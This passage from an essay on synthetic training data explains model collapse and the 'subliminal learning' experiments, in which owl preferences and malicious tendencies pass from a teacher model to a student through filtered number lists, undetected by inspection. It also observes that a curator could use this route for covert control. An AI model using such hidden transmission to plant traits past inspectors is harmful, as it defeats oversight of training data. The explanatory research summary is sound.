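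Repeating the process brings a further loss. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each model learns only from the previous one's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose that one document in a thousand expresses a certain view, and that a model writes 1,000 new documents in the same proportions. The chance that none of them expresses it is

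0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent, and once the view is gone, later generations cannot recover it. A larger sample makes this less likely at each step. A curator who wants uniformity might welcome the loss, but it falls on rare facts in chemistry as readily as on rare opinions, and the curator doesn't pick which.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Even a curator who could read every synthetic document might miss what a model would learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer containing anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent before the fine-tuning.

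Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The team repeated the experiment with a model that had become malicious through fine-tuning, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers sometimes answered harmless questions by recommending violence or crime. Other models could not reliably detect the trait by inspecting the data.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. The researchers offer a mathematical explanation. In simplified form, suppose that both models start from the same parameters, and that a little training has shifted the first model, the teacher, by an amount d. The second model, the student, now learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated task. Let J be the table of how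 much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and one small training step moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The part of that movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the task. It usually brings the student a little closer in every respect, including its preferences among animals. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

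A model trained from scratch starts from new random parameters, so this mechanism should have little effect in pretraining, even on a wholly synthetic corpus. The risk is greater in later stages, when developers often train a model on text from a closely related one. If xAI retrained an existing Grok on documents rewritten by another version of it, the new model could pick up the rewriter's habits even from documents on unrelated subjects such as crystal growth or train timetables.

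Using an unrelated model as the writer would block this subliminal route but open the ordinary one, in which a model's tastes are visible in what it writes. That probably happened with the three companies' compassion documents. The subliminal route gives a curator additional control, which outside inspectors would struggle to notice, but only if the curator knows exactly what the writing model is like. Otherwise, the curator will pass on traits that nobody chose.
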